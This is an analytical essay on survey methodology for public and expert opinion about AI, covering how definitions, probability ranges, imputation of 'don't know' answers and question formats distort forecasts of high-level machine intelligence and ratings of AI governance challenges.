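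The missing instruction about scientific disruption could account for a 70-year delay only if researchers thought a serious disruption quite likely. Adoption is perhaps the most plausible remaining explanation, though nobody has tested it. The word "occupation" brings to mind people with contracts and licenses, and researchers could easily imagine surgeons keeping their jobs long after a machine could perform surgery.

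AI Impacts also estimated the date indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extrapolating. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, which supports the 24 years from the direct question about tasks over the 93 years from the question about occupations.

Whatever the cause, two questions about nearly the same event produced dates 69 to 104 years apart. That is two to three times the gap between the public and the researchers, so the latter gap is not too large for wording to explain. Full automation should be no harder to reach than high-level machine intelligence, and possibly easier, but respondents gave it the later date. It is therefore risky to assume that the stricter of two definitions will produce the later forecast.

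### AGI in two years

Some surveys give no definition. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes toward AI and other nonhuman minds, runs a survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes a supplement to AIMS that 1,099 American adults answered between May and July 2023. The researchers recruited them from several online panels and balanced the sample by age, gender, race, income and education.

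Survey respondents estimated how many years it would take until the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence. For each, they could also answer that it had already happened or never would. The median estimate was two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence. These medians exclude everyone who answered "never", so they are lower than they would be for the whole sample.

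The Sentience Institute deliberately left the terms undefined because experts don't agree on definitions, and because it wanted a baseline of what the public understands by the words, to build on as the debate develops. It interprets the answers more or less literally, as showing that the median adult expects AI to become general first and to reach human and superhuman levels shortly afterwards.

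Alternatively, someone who has never seen the term "artificial general intelligence" could easily take it to mean AI in general, which already existed in 2023. "Human-level" is easier to understand. That would explain why the forecast date for AGI was three years earlier than the one for human-level AI, even though many experts use the two terms almost interchangeably.

The identical medians for human-level AI and superintelligence are also suspicious. People may expect superintelligence to follow immediately from human-level AI, as some researchers do. But the median was again five years when Anthis and colleagues asked a separate sample about sentient AI in the main AIMS survey of spring 2023. They did define that term, as AI with the capacity for positive and negative experiences. Perhaps people enter "five years" to mean "fairly soon", whatever the milestone.

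A median also does not show how much people disagree. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found that people disagreed widely about when AGI and uncontrollable superintelligence would emerge.

The AIMS answers can still be useful, but not as forecasts. The Sentience Institute argues that people who expect powerful AI within a few years will support legislation sooner, and that could be true even if they have only a vague idea of what they expect. In mid-2023, the median respondent expected AGI in two years, which would have been mid-2025. We can't tell whether that was right, because the question didn't specify what would count as AGI.

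Among people who do read the criteria, the criteria affect forecasts more than the label does. For example, the Sentience Institute looked at Metaculus, a website where people forecast events under detailed written criteria. In December 2023, its users expected AGI in 2032 under one set of criteria and a "weak" version in 2026 under another. They also expected superintelligence about two years after the weak version, roughly four years before AGI, although most scholars consider superintelligence the more advanced of the two.

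### A wording change that made no difference

In the 2018 split ballot on careful management, by contrast, it made no clear difference whether the statement was about AI, robots or both. Zhang and Dafoe had adapted the statement from a 2017 European Union poll. Across the three versions, 82% of Americans agreed, according to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the survey report.

With about 650 people per version, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about four points, but not a large one. The finding let Zhang and Dafoe pool all three groups and compare the result with Europe, where 88% had agreed.

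When the same survey asked which products use AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, the choice of term changed the answers considerably, so respondents do pay some attention to which technology a question is about. The statement about careful management was just very easy to agree with. Only 6% disagreed, and someone who favors caution with new technology can agree with all three versions without thinking about how AI differs from robots. Respondents can't answer a timeline question that way, because they have to picture a particular milestone and guess how far away it is.

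### An experiment that would settle it

No published survey, even from 2025 or 2026, seems to have randomly assigned members of the public to different definitions of AGI, superintelligence or high-level machine intelligence. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers and the public the same questions about AI experience, but the comparison it reports is between two answer formats, fixed dates and fixed probabilities, not between definitions.

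To test whether the definition changes the forecast, a pollster could give half of a public sample the 2018 definition and the other half the 2016 definition, and do the same with a sample of researchers in the same month. Everyone would get the same answer format and the same instruction about scientific disruption. The difference between the halves of each sample would show the effect of the definition, and the difference between researchers and the public given the same definition would show how much of the gap between them remains.

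A survey comparing the two definitions wouldn't need to be large. In 2016, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, while in 2018 the public gave it an average chance of 54% within ten. If the definition explained the whole gap, people who read the harder definition should give answers near 10%. The middle half of the public's answers in 2018 lay between 30% and 70%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 30 points. With 100 people per version, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points, so a drop of more than 40 points would be unmistakable. The pollster would need a few hundred people per version to reliably detect an effect a quarter of that size.

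Testing more versions could show which part of a definition affects the forecast. One version could change only "almost all tasks" to "every task", and another could add only the condition about cost. To find out why forecasts for full automation are so late, a pollster could independently vary whether the question mentions tasks or occupations and whether it follows the warm-up questions about particular jobs.

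Asking respondents afterwards what they had been forecasting would also help. For example, a survey could ask whether a system would count if it did all office work but couldn't fix a pipe. If researchers said no and the public said yes, the two groups would have interpreted the same definition differently.

If the public gave nearly the same probabilities for the easy definition and the hard one, Zhang and Dafoe would be right, because the definition couldn't explain why the public's forecasts are so early. It would also mean that the 54% wasn't really a forecast of the milestone in the question.

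## How answer scales and missing answers shape probability estimates

Only people who gave no estimate count as 54%, because none of the ranges in the 2018 questionnaire has 54% as its midpoint. The question mentions a slider from 0% to 100%, but the answer choices are the same seven ranges as for the question about harm from AI, plus "I don't know". To calculate averages, Zhang and Dafoe replaced each range with its midpoint, so an answer of 40–60% counts as 50% and an answer of 60–80% counts as 70%.

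### The median respondent didn't know

The tables from the YouGov survey give the weighted answers for ten years ahead.

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 | Counted as | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.5% | 4.46% |
| 5–20% | 12.5% | 8.19% |
| 20–40% | 30% | 14.84% |
| 40–60% | 50% | 20.34% |
| 60–80% | 70% | 21.08% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% | 10.69% |
| Over 95% | 97.5% | 7.40% |
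| Don't know or skipped | See below | 13.00% |

The 87% who gave an estimate have a mean of

$$\frac{4.46\times 2.5+8.19\times 12.5+\dots+7.40\times 97.5}{87.00}=\frac{4708.2}{87.00}\approx 54.1$$

The other 13% of the sample answered "don't know" or gave no answer. According to the methods appendix from the Center for the Governance of AI, Zhang and Dafoe recoded these responses to the weighted mean, 54.1%. Statisticians call this imputation.

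The median is the middle estimate when respondents are ordered from lowest to highest. The first 47.8% chose 50% or less, and the people with imputed answers occupy the range from 47.8% to 60.8%, so the median falls among them. The "median respondent" in the headline is therefore someone who didn't know or skipped the question, and the 54% is the mean of everyone else's answers.

This is a calculation from the published tables, and Zhang and Dafoe don't mention it. Their summary gives identical medians and means for 10 and 20 years, which is a clue. The same calculation for the other two dates shows that the 20-year median is imputed too.

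| Years ahead | Mean of those who answered | Published median | Is the published median imputed? | Median range among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.1% | 54% | Yes | 40–60% |
| 20 | 70.4% | 70% | Yes | 60–80% |
| 50 | 79.7% | 88% | No | 80–95% |

The 54% figure is still a fairly good rough summary of the public's forecast. The median among people who answered lies in the 40–60% range, and would be about 56% if their answers were spread evenly within that range, so "around half" would have been an accurate headline.

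Imputation distorts comparisons between groups more. The published median is 50% for people with a computer science or engineering degree and 54% for people without one. The 50% is the midpoint of the 40–60% answer range, while the 54% is the value imputed for missing answers. Among people who answered, both groups' medians almost certainly lie in that range, so the four-point difference is an artifact of imputation. The means, 48% and 55%, are a better guide, though they probably understate the difference a little because imputation gives nonrespondents in both groups the same value.

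Recoding "don't know" answers to the mean also assumes that these people, if pressed, would have answered like everyone else on average. If they had all chosen the lowest range, the overall mean would be 47%, and if they had all chosen the highest, it would be 60%. Whatever they would have answered, the mean would fall between these two figures. The estimate also depends on treating each answer as the midpoint of its range. If everyone who answered had meant the bottom of their range, the mean would be 46%, and if everyone had meant the top, it would be 63%.

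Less visibly, imputation also shrinks the margin of error, because the 257 filled-in answers increase the sample size without adding any variation. A margin calculated from all 2,000 values is about 13% smaller than one calculated from the 1,743 real answers. In their regressions, Zhang and Dafoe added a variable that marks missing answers whenever more than 10% were missing. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't correct a median. It would have been simpler to leave out the people who didn't know and report their share next to the result.

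Zhang and Dafoe seem to have filled in missing answers about harm from AI using answers about other risks. People who gave an estimate put the likelihood of widespread harm within ten years at 43.8% on average, but the published mean is 45%. Replacing the missing answers with the average for all 15 global risks in the survey, about 56%, gives exactly 45%. The same method gives the published 49% for weapons of mass destruction, where the people who answered averaged 48.3%. If Zhang and Dafoe did this, it moved the mean for every risk slightly toward the overall average and raised the mean for harm from AI about one percentage point above what respondents estimated.

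### Eight catastrophes in ten years

A bigger worry is that the ranges may have influenced people's answers. The best evidence comes from the 15 global risks, which respondents rated on the same scale. Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely each risk was within ten years, and defined a global risk as something that could cause a significant negative impact for at least a tenth of the world's population.

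The mean answers ranged from 45% for harm from AI or synthetic biology to 69% for natural disasters. They add up to 8.41, so Americans in effect expected about eight of the 15 events to happen by 2028. The expected number of events is the sum of their probabilities even if one disaster makes another more likely, so this figure doesn't depend on the risks being independent, although GovAI says it does.

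If everyone had answered 50% to everything, the total would have been 7.5.

GovAI regards eight as an overestimate and offers three explanations. People may believe the world is much worse off than it is. They may have interpreted "significant negative impact" as something fairly minor, although they rated the typical impact between moderate and severe. Or they may have centered their answers on the middle option, 40–60%, in which case the likelihoods "should not be interpreted literally in the absolute sense".

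The detailed tables give some support to the third explanation. The middle range was the most common answer for eight of the 15 risks, including AI. Its label, "equally likely as unlikely", also makes it a natural choice for someone who has no idea but doesn't want to admit it. Because the seven midpoints are symmetrical, people who picked a range at random would average exactly 50%.

But the wording of the questionnaire may also explain the answers. The condition about a tenth of the world's population appears only in the introduction, and the descriptions of the individual risks are milder. Natural disasters, for example, only have to "cause large numbers of deaths" and damage, which happens in almost every decade. A respondent who went by that description should have answered close to 100%, so 69% would be too low.

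A total of eight catastrophes also looks less absurd now than it did in January 2019. Respondents gave a massive spread of infectious disease a 50% chance and a global recession 56%, and Covid-19 caused both within two years. The total shows that their average answer was close to the middle of the scale, but given these events, it doesn't prove that people overestimate danger.

The ranking of the risks is more informative than the probabilities themselves. Respondents and the nearly 1,000 experts whom the World Economic Forum surveyed both ranked extreme weather, natural disasters and cyber attacks as the three most likely risks. A pull toward the middle of the scale shrinks the differences between risks but needn't change their order. We can reasonably conclude from the survey that Americans in 2018 thought harm from AI was less likely than a cyber attack, but the 45% figure is much less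 reliable.

GovAI's warning about literal interpretation applies equally to the 54%, which comes from the same seven ranges. The rise in forecasts from 54% for ten years to 70% and 80% for the later dates shows that not everyone answered at random, but people with no view on the matter could still have contributed to it. Respondents saw the three dates together, and anyone can work out that the probability should not fall with time, so a person with no view could start near the middle and go up from there.

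When people answer several probability questions side by side, the response scale can influence their answers, even if they know the subject well. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which medical experts marked a set of probabilities on one line, labeled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts felt the line gave them little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat.

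A split ballot could measure how much the middle option attracts answers. Half the sample would get the 2018 ranges, and the other half would get a scale with finer steps at the low end, so that its middle option was, say, 10–20%. If people have real estimates, the two groups should give similar probabilities. If the mean were much lower in the second group, much of the original 54% would be due to the answer options.

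### An implied risk of 80%

People's tendency to choose answers near the middle of the scale also undermines a calculation that GovAI made from two of the survey's questions. Respondents gave harm from AI within ten years a 45% chance and high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance. If AI could cause a global catastrophe only after reaching that level, the chance of catastrophe given high-level machine intelligence would be $0.45/0.54\approx 0.83$, which GovAI reports as 80%.

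Without that assumption, harm can come about in two ways. Write $h$ for its probability if high-level machine intelligence exists within ten years and $g$ for its probability if it doesn't. Then

$$0.45=0.54\,h+0.46\,g$$

The 83% figure for $h$ is correct only if $g=0$, meaning that respondents considered less advanced AI completely harmless. If they thought it had a 30% chance of causing widespread harm, $h$ would be 58%. If they thought the level of AI made no difference, $h$ would be 45%. The 83% is therefore the highest value that fits the two averages.

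The question about harm came at the start of the survey, before respondents had read a description of high-level machine intelligence. It covered intended and unintended consequences of AI for people, the economy and the environment, so a respondent could easily have been thinking about job losses or military drones instead.

Dividing one average answer by another can also mislead when both are near the middle of the scale. If everyone picked ranges at random, both averages would be 50% and the implied risk would be 100%.

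The survey also asked directly about the consequences of high-level machine intelligence, and the answers were much less pessimistic. Some 34% expected it to be bad for humanity in the long run, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", while 27% expected it to be good. These are shares of people, not probabilities, and they concern the long run, so they don't strictly contradict the 80%. But it would be odd for the average person to give a catastrophe an 80% chance when only a third expect a bad outcome.

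GovAI states its assumption and recommends further work on these beliefs. The public data would allow a quick test of the assumption. Anyone who thinks that only high-level machine intelligence can cause such harm should rate the harm as no more likely than the development of that technology. If many of the 573 people who rated the likelihood of harm from AI rated it as more likely, the assumption would be wrong for them.

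### Five percent or one in 15 million

The lowest range in the 2018 survey, "under 5%", doesn't distinguish between small risks. Someone who believes a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance has to choose that range and is then counted as answering 2.5%, which is 25,000 times their actual estimate. An error that size hardly matters for a question about recessions but matters a great deal for one about human extinction.

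Letting people enter their own percentage doesn't solve the problem, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in 2022 when it ran a tournament on the risk of various disasters. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, reports that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States.

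The graduates first answered in percent. In a follow-up survey, they filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after the institute showed them ten examples of known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
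|---|---|---|
| Experts, in percent | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, in percent | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, in percent | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, as "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The new method cut the graduates' median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000, and their estimate for AI by 600,000. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the survey in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When he saw the first set of answers, he wondered whether the institute had learned anything from the experts, because people recruited online had given such similar numbers. After the second set, he thought the similarity should make people more cautious about the experts' numbers too.

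*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters spent four months trying to persuade one another, but neither side materially changed the other's views. A new answer format changed the graduates' estimates far more than this debate changed the forecasters'.

It isn't clear what caused the change, because the follow-up introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format together. The graduates had also answered the question before, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answer was too high. The institute later tried a list without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability on it. Karger said in an interview with Rodriguez that these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

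People who wanted to express a very low risk were probably doing something similar the first time. When answering in percent, people tend to put "very unlikely" at 1% or 2% because they rarely use decimals. Karger also describes a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and estimated about 15%.

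The median can fall sharply even if almost half of respondents keep the same answer. Suppose that 51 people out of 100 say 2% and the other 49 say 20%. If the 51 switch to 1 in 30 million and the rest don't change their answers, the median falls from 2% to 1 in 30 million, but the mean falls only from 10.8% to 9.8%. The two summaries lead to opposite conclusions about how worried the public is. Pollsters should publish the whole distribution, especially for questions like this one.

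Elsey and Moss's 2023 report for the research organization Rethink Priorities describes a US survey with a similarly lopsided distribution of answers. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. A journalist could use the first figure to report that Americans dismiss the risk, or the second to report that they take it very seriously. Changing the 1% answers to one in a million would not change the median, because those answers are already in the lower half. The median would fall only if people who chose higher numbers also lowered their answers.

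The 15% is also much higher than the 2% from the institute's college graduates, although both surveys used percentages. Education and wording might each explain some of the difference, but the two surveys differ in too many ways to tell.

Research on communicating risk doesn't clearly favor one format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expressing chances below 1% as a number of cases, because percentages would need decimals. But it warns that people can misread "1 in X". Some think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. If any of the graduates made this mistake, they would have entered a huge X to express a huge risk. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a study of weather forecasts in which people understood probabilities better than frequencies, contrary to earlier research.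 Asking for the same estimate in both formats, and pointing out any conflict, would at least catch the people who misread one of them.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed a better experiment, in which one group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing only everyday examples. This would separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that experts and superforecasters would probably be less affected, since the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems likely, but the institute had not tested it by September 2024, when Rodriguez and Harris published the interview.

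Nobody can check estimates of the risk of human extinction, so the institute began testing different ways of asking about low probabilities on questions with known answers, such as deaths from lightning. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods produce more accurate estimates than others, though Karger wasn't sure this would hold up. Even if it does, a method that works for deaths from lightning may not work for AI, where people have no statistics or experience to draw on.

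The same people's answers produced medians of 2% and 1 in 30 million, so for now neither can be quoted as the public's estimate of the risk. Polls that ask people to answer in words, such as "very concerned", avoid this problem but have others.

### From three answers to one date

Timeline questions come in two formats. Fixed-year questions ask for the probability that an event will have happened by a given year. Fixed-probability questions ask for the year by which the event has a given probability, such as 50%, of having happened. The 2018 survey used the first format and Walsh's survey used the second.

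Grace and colleagues found that the choice of format affected the answers to all their prediction questions. In principle it shouldn't, because a person with consistent beliefs has a single probability curve that rises over time, and the two formats ask about different points on it. The researchers had no good grounds for preferring either format, so they used both and averaged the results.

To get from a few points to a date, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. The curve is the cumulative form of the gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for waiting times:

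$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here $t$ is the number of years from the survey, $k$ controls the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent, a computer finds the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the answers. Researchers then average everyone's curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Zhang and Dafoe applied this method to the American public's answers and got 2026.

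If someone answers 50%, 70% and 87.5% for 10, 20 and 50 years, the curve can't match all three answers exactly because it has only two adjustable numbers, but it comes close, at about 52%, 68% and 88%. It also gives a chance of about one in six that high-level machine intelligence arrives within the first year. The respondent never said this, but it follows from the shape of the curve, which has to start at zero and climb steeply to reach 50% by the tenth year.

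The survey didn't ask about any date before 2028, so the 2026 date depends on this kind of reconstruction. At ten years, the average of the curves should be close to the average answer, 54%, so it must pass 50% shortly before 2028. The 2026 date is therefore largely a restatement of the 54% and doesn't independently confirm it.

Averaging the curves can also produce a date that nobody believes in. If one person is certain that high-level machine intelligence will arrive within five years and another is certain it won't arrive this century, the average curve reaches 50% by year five and stays there for the rest of the century. Averaging makes sense for someone who wants a single forecast that takes everyone's view into account, but the result is not the typical person's view.

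Missing answers and the use of midpoints have little effect on the date when the public's average estimate reaches 50%. Even if everyone who didn't know had chosen the lowest range, that date would be around 2030. It would be much the same if everyone who answered had meant the bottom of their range. Neither assumption could bring the public's date anywhere near the researchers' date of 2061.

The question format might matter more. The comparison with researchers set the public's fixed-year answers against an average of both formats, so the 35-year gap includes an unknown effect of format as well as any effect of the definition. Walsh asked his experts and readers the same fixed-probability questions, so his survey doesn't have this problem, and his readers still gave much earlier dates than his experts. The readers' date of 2039 was 13 years later than the date the public gave in 2018, but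 the readers were also better educated and read a different definition, so the format may not explain that difference.

One particular reason to suspect it, though, is that people who lean toward the middle of a fixed-year scale give the first date on the list a probability of about 50%, so the fitted curve reaches 50% at about that date. In 2018 the first date was ten years away, and the fitted curve reached 50% at eight. A pollster could test this by asking half of a new sample about 10, 20 and 50 years and the other half about 20, 40 and 100. People with a real forecast in mind would give 20 years the same probability in both versions. If the second group gave it only about 54%, their fitted date would be roughly a decade later than the first group's, even though only the list of years differed.

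## How surveys define AI governance challenges

The 2018 survey used a fixed list of 13 "AI governance challenges", each with a title and a short description, instead of asking Americans to name the problems with AI that worried them. YouGov randomly chose five of the 13 for each respondent and showed them one at a time. Respondents rated how likely each challenge was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, first for the United States and then for the world, and how important it was to manage.

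The likelihood questions used the same seven probability ranges as the timeline question. The importance question had four possible answers, scored from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important"). The survey asked between 738 and 807 people about each challenge.

| Title shown to respondents | Likelihood, US | Likelihood, worldwide | Importance (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect data privacy | 67% | 69% | 2.62 |
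| Prevent AI cyber attacks against governments, companies, organizations, and individuals | 66% | 69% | 2.59 |
| Ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons | 55% | 62% | 2.58 |
| Prevent AI-assisted surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties | 69% | 71% | 2.56 |
| Make sure autonomous vehicles are safe | 62% | 61% | 2.56 |
| Make sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values | 60% | 64% | 2.55 |
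| Fairness and transparency in AI used in hiring | 60% | 62% | 2.54 |
| Fairness and transparency in AI used in criminal justice | 56% | 58% | 2.53 |
| Prevent AI from being used to spread fake and harmful content online | 69% | 71% | 2.53 |
| Accuracy and transparency in AI used for disease diagnosis | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| Prevent escalation of a U.S.-China AI arms race | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| Guarantee a good standard of living for those who lose their jobs to automation | 62% | 65% | 2.50 |
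| Prevent critical AI systems failures | 55% | 58% | 2.47 |

Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put four challenges at the top: data privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance, and digital manipulation (their label for fake and harmful content). They note that the media were covering all four widely at the time.

The tables for the YouGov survey rank the challenges by likelihood multiplied by importance, a method described as giving the two equal weight. In practice, likelihood almost entirely determines the ranking, because the highest likelihood score is 26% above the lowest, while the highest importance score is only 6% above the lowest. Digital manipulation is in the top four because people thought it likely, although it ties for eighth by importance alone. Autonomous weapons rank third by importance but 11th when their importance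 is multiplied by their likelihood in the United States.

The importance ratings are too close together to rank the challenges with much confidence. Each rating has a margin of error of about 0.05, and the difference between two ratings has a margin of about 0.08. Data privacy is rated above the challenges in the bottom half of the table, but its lead over the next few could be due to chance. As with the global risks, Zhang and Dafoe seem to have replaced "don't know" answers (11% to 15% per challenge) with the overall average. Among people who answered, the ratings range from 2.46 to 2.63.

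The perceived importance of AI governance challenges varied far more by age than by challenge. According to Zhang and Dafoe, 85% of Americans older than 73 considered each of these challenges very important, compared with 40% of those younger than 38. The difference between data privacy (64%) and critical systems failures (53%) was only 11 points.

### One question, 13 descriptions

Earlier surveys mostly covered a single issue, such as facial recognition. Zhang and Dafoe asked the same question about many issues so that the answers would be comparable. They considered this an improvement, and it was, but the issue descriptions above the question differ in ways that could affect the answers.

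Some titles propose a policy, such as "Ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons" or the guarantee of a good standard of living. Respondents then had to judge how likely "this AI governance challenge" was to affect large numbers of people, which could mean the weapons or the ban. The question about importance is also hard to answer for someone who fears such weapons but thinks a ban would be useless. The word "ban" doesn't seem to have put many people off, since only 1.2% rated that challenge "not at all important", the second-lowest share on the list. For the guarantee, that share was 2.8%, the third-highest. Some of those people may have worried about unemployment but disliked the proposed remedy.

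Three of the 13 descriptions mention a benefit. Respondents read that AI might make less biased decisions than humans in hiring and in criminal justice, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the number of soldiers in combat. These three challenges were among the four that respondents thought least likely to affect Americans, and none of the four they thought most likely had a benefit in its description. With only 13 items, this could easily be a coincidence, and news coverage could explain it equally well, but pollsters who want to compare problems should describe them all in the same way.

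The descriptions also vary in certainty and length. The one for digital manipulation states as fact that governments and private groups have used AI to manipulate internet users, while seven others use the phrase "some worry". The arms race description includes the phrases "leading analysts" and "extreme dangers" and runs to about 90 words, compared with about 40 for autonomous vehicles.

The printed description of the criminal justice item contains a mistake. It introduces AI that helps with sentencing and parole, then mentions its potential to make "less biased hiring decisions than humans", a sentence evidently copied from the hiring item. If respondents saw the same text, the mistake probably confused only those who read carefully. Respondents gave criminal justice a likelihood four points lower than hiring, but the mistake is only one of several possible reasons.

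An experiment later in the same survey suggests how much a worrying description can affect answers. YouGov told a control group only that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Another group also read about the race's dangers, in nearly the same words as the challenge description, and a warning from Elon Musk about a third world war. When asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even at the risk of worsening the race, 14% of the control group disagreed, compared with 20% of those who had read the warnings. For ten of the 13 challenges, the share who answered "very important" lies between 54% and 59%, so a six-point shift caused by differences in description could be enough to reorder most of the list.

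### A tenth of humanity

Zhang and Dafoe's description of "value alignment" includes the fear that AI systems could unintentionally act against their users' values, "such as physically harming people", which sounds like harm to individuals. Their description of "critical AI systems failure" mentions accidents in military systems or infrastructure that could kill "10 percent or more of all humans", which in 2018 meant more than 700 million people. Yet the public rated critical AI systems failure as less important than value alignment, and put it last of all 13 challenges.

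Zhang and Dafoe noticed this. They presume that people would consider the death of a tenth of humanity much more important if it happened, and conclude that respondents discounted it as improbable. On this view, a rating of importance already includes a judgment of likelihood:

$$\text{importance}=\text{likelihood}\times\text{harm}$$

The trouble is that respondents didn't call it improbable. On average they gave critical failures a 55% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans, against 60% for value alignment. If importance were likelihood times harm, the lower rating would require that

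$$0.55\times h_{\text{failure}}<0.60\times h_{\text{alignment}}$$

so the harm from critical failures could be at most 9% greater than the harm from misaligned systems. Nobody who had taken in the figure of 10% of all humans could think that.

The explanation doesn't fit the rest of the list very well either. Across the 13 challenges, importance and likelihood in the United States correlate at about 0.4, or about 0.3 without critical failures, the item that needs explaining. Respondents gave autonomous weapons the lowest likelihood in the United States but the third-highest importance. The worldwide likelihood for these weapons is also below average, so likelihood would not readily explain their importance even if people were thinking of foreign wars.

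Respondents may not have been estimating the chance of mass death. The question was whether the challenge would "impact large numbers of people", and a failed power grid would do that. The same sample gave only a 45% chance to widespread harm from AI, a much milder event. So respondents may have given 55% for power cuts while dismissing the 700 million deaths as science fiction. In that case Zhang and Dafoe could be right that people discounted the catastrophe, but the survey did not measure how likely they thought those deaths were.

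The word "important" is also vague. Respondents rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage the challenge in the next ten years. They could take "important" to mean how urgent the problem is, or how much good those institutions could do about it. Someone very worried about a problem might still give it a low rating because they expect the institutions to fail.

The scale stops at 3, so a person who thinks both problems are very important gives both the top score, even if one seems much worse. The average therefore mostly reflects how many people are concerned, and hardly at all how strongly. Respondents who skimmed the descriptions would have been comparing the titles. Few people will object to making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", while "Critical AI systems failures" sounds like a technical problem for specialists.

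The result could also be partly due to chance. Among people who gave an answer, the two ratings differ by 0.09, just over the margin of error. The 13 challenges form 78 pairs, and about four of those pairs would differ by more than the margin even if the public considered all the challenges equally important. But a tie between these two would be nearly as surprising as the actual result.

A split ballot could separate some of these explanations. Half the sample would read a description of critical failures that includes the sentence on 10% of humanity, and the other half would read about a long blackout instead. If the milder blackout version got a higher rating, disbelief would be the likely cause of the other version's lower rating.

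### The same list for researchers

Something close to the milder version exists, but only for machine learning researchers. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reused the 13 challenges in the 2019 survey, which also asked these researchers for timelines. They contacted 3,030 researchers, of whom 524 completed at least part of the survey and 430 rated the challenges.

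These respondents also saw five random items and rated their importance from 0 to 3, but they read only the titles, several of which the team had reworded.

| Challenge | What the public read | What researchers read | Public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical failures | Accidents that could kill 10% or more of humanity | A multi-day regional power outage or a trillion-dollar market crash | 2.47 | 2.57 |
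| Value alignment | Title, plus physical harm as an example | Title only | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban on their use | Treaties to prevent their misuse | 2.58 | 2.47 |
| US and China | An arms race that could involve nuclear weapons | "Risks from US-China competition over AI" | 2.52 | 1.77 |
| Hiring | Title, plus benefits and risks | Title only | 2.54 | 2.18 |

Researchers rated critical failures well above value alignment, while the public rated them below it. A power outage thus got a higher rating than the death of hundreds of millions. This is consistent with the 10% figure having made the public skeptical. But researchers may also take engineering failures more seriously than laypeople do, or they may have found "aligned with human values" too vague.

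By far the largest difference, 0.75 on a three-point scale, concerns the United States and China. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their phrasing contributed to it, since researchers may believe in the risk but doubt that companies and governments can reduce it by careful management. The text shown to the public may have contributed just as much, because ordinary Americans had just read about catastrophic accidents and nuclear escalation, while researchers had read one line about competition. The gap is probably too large for wording alone to explain, but measuring the effect of wording would require giving both groups the same text.

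The answer format also differed, since researchers used a slider with one decimal place while the public chose from four fixed answers. Someone whose true rating is 2.6 can enter 2.6 on the slider but has to choose 3 from the fixed answers. If many people have ratings like this, the slider will produce lower averages even if the two groups hold the same opinions. Averaged over all 13 challenges, researchers gave 2.40 and the public 2.54, and the format could account for some of the gap.

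Zhang and colleagues report considerable overlap between researchers and the public, with data privacy, surveillance and autonomous vehicles in both groups' top five. They also found that researchers gave slightly more importance to criminal justice, autonomous vehicles and critical failures, but these differences are 0.10 or less, with margins of error of about 0.11, so they may not be real. Researchers' lower ratings for hiring, value alignment, unemployment and cyber attacks differ from the public's by more than the margin of error.

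Comparisons within the researchers' own answers are more reliable. The titles for hiring and criminal justice differ only in where the AI is used, and researchers rated them 2.18 and 2.59, so they clearly care more about bias in criminal justice than in hiring. The public rated the two almost equally, at 2.54 and 2.53.

### Five at a time, and no ranking

Showing each person only five challenges kept the survey short. Rating all 13 would have meant reading 13 paragraphs and answering 39 questions. The survey as run took the median respondent 13 minutes. Because the challenges were assigned at random, the groups that rated different challenges are comparable.

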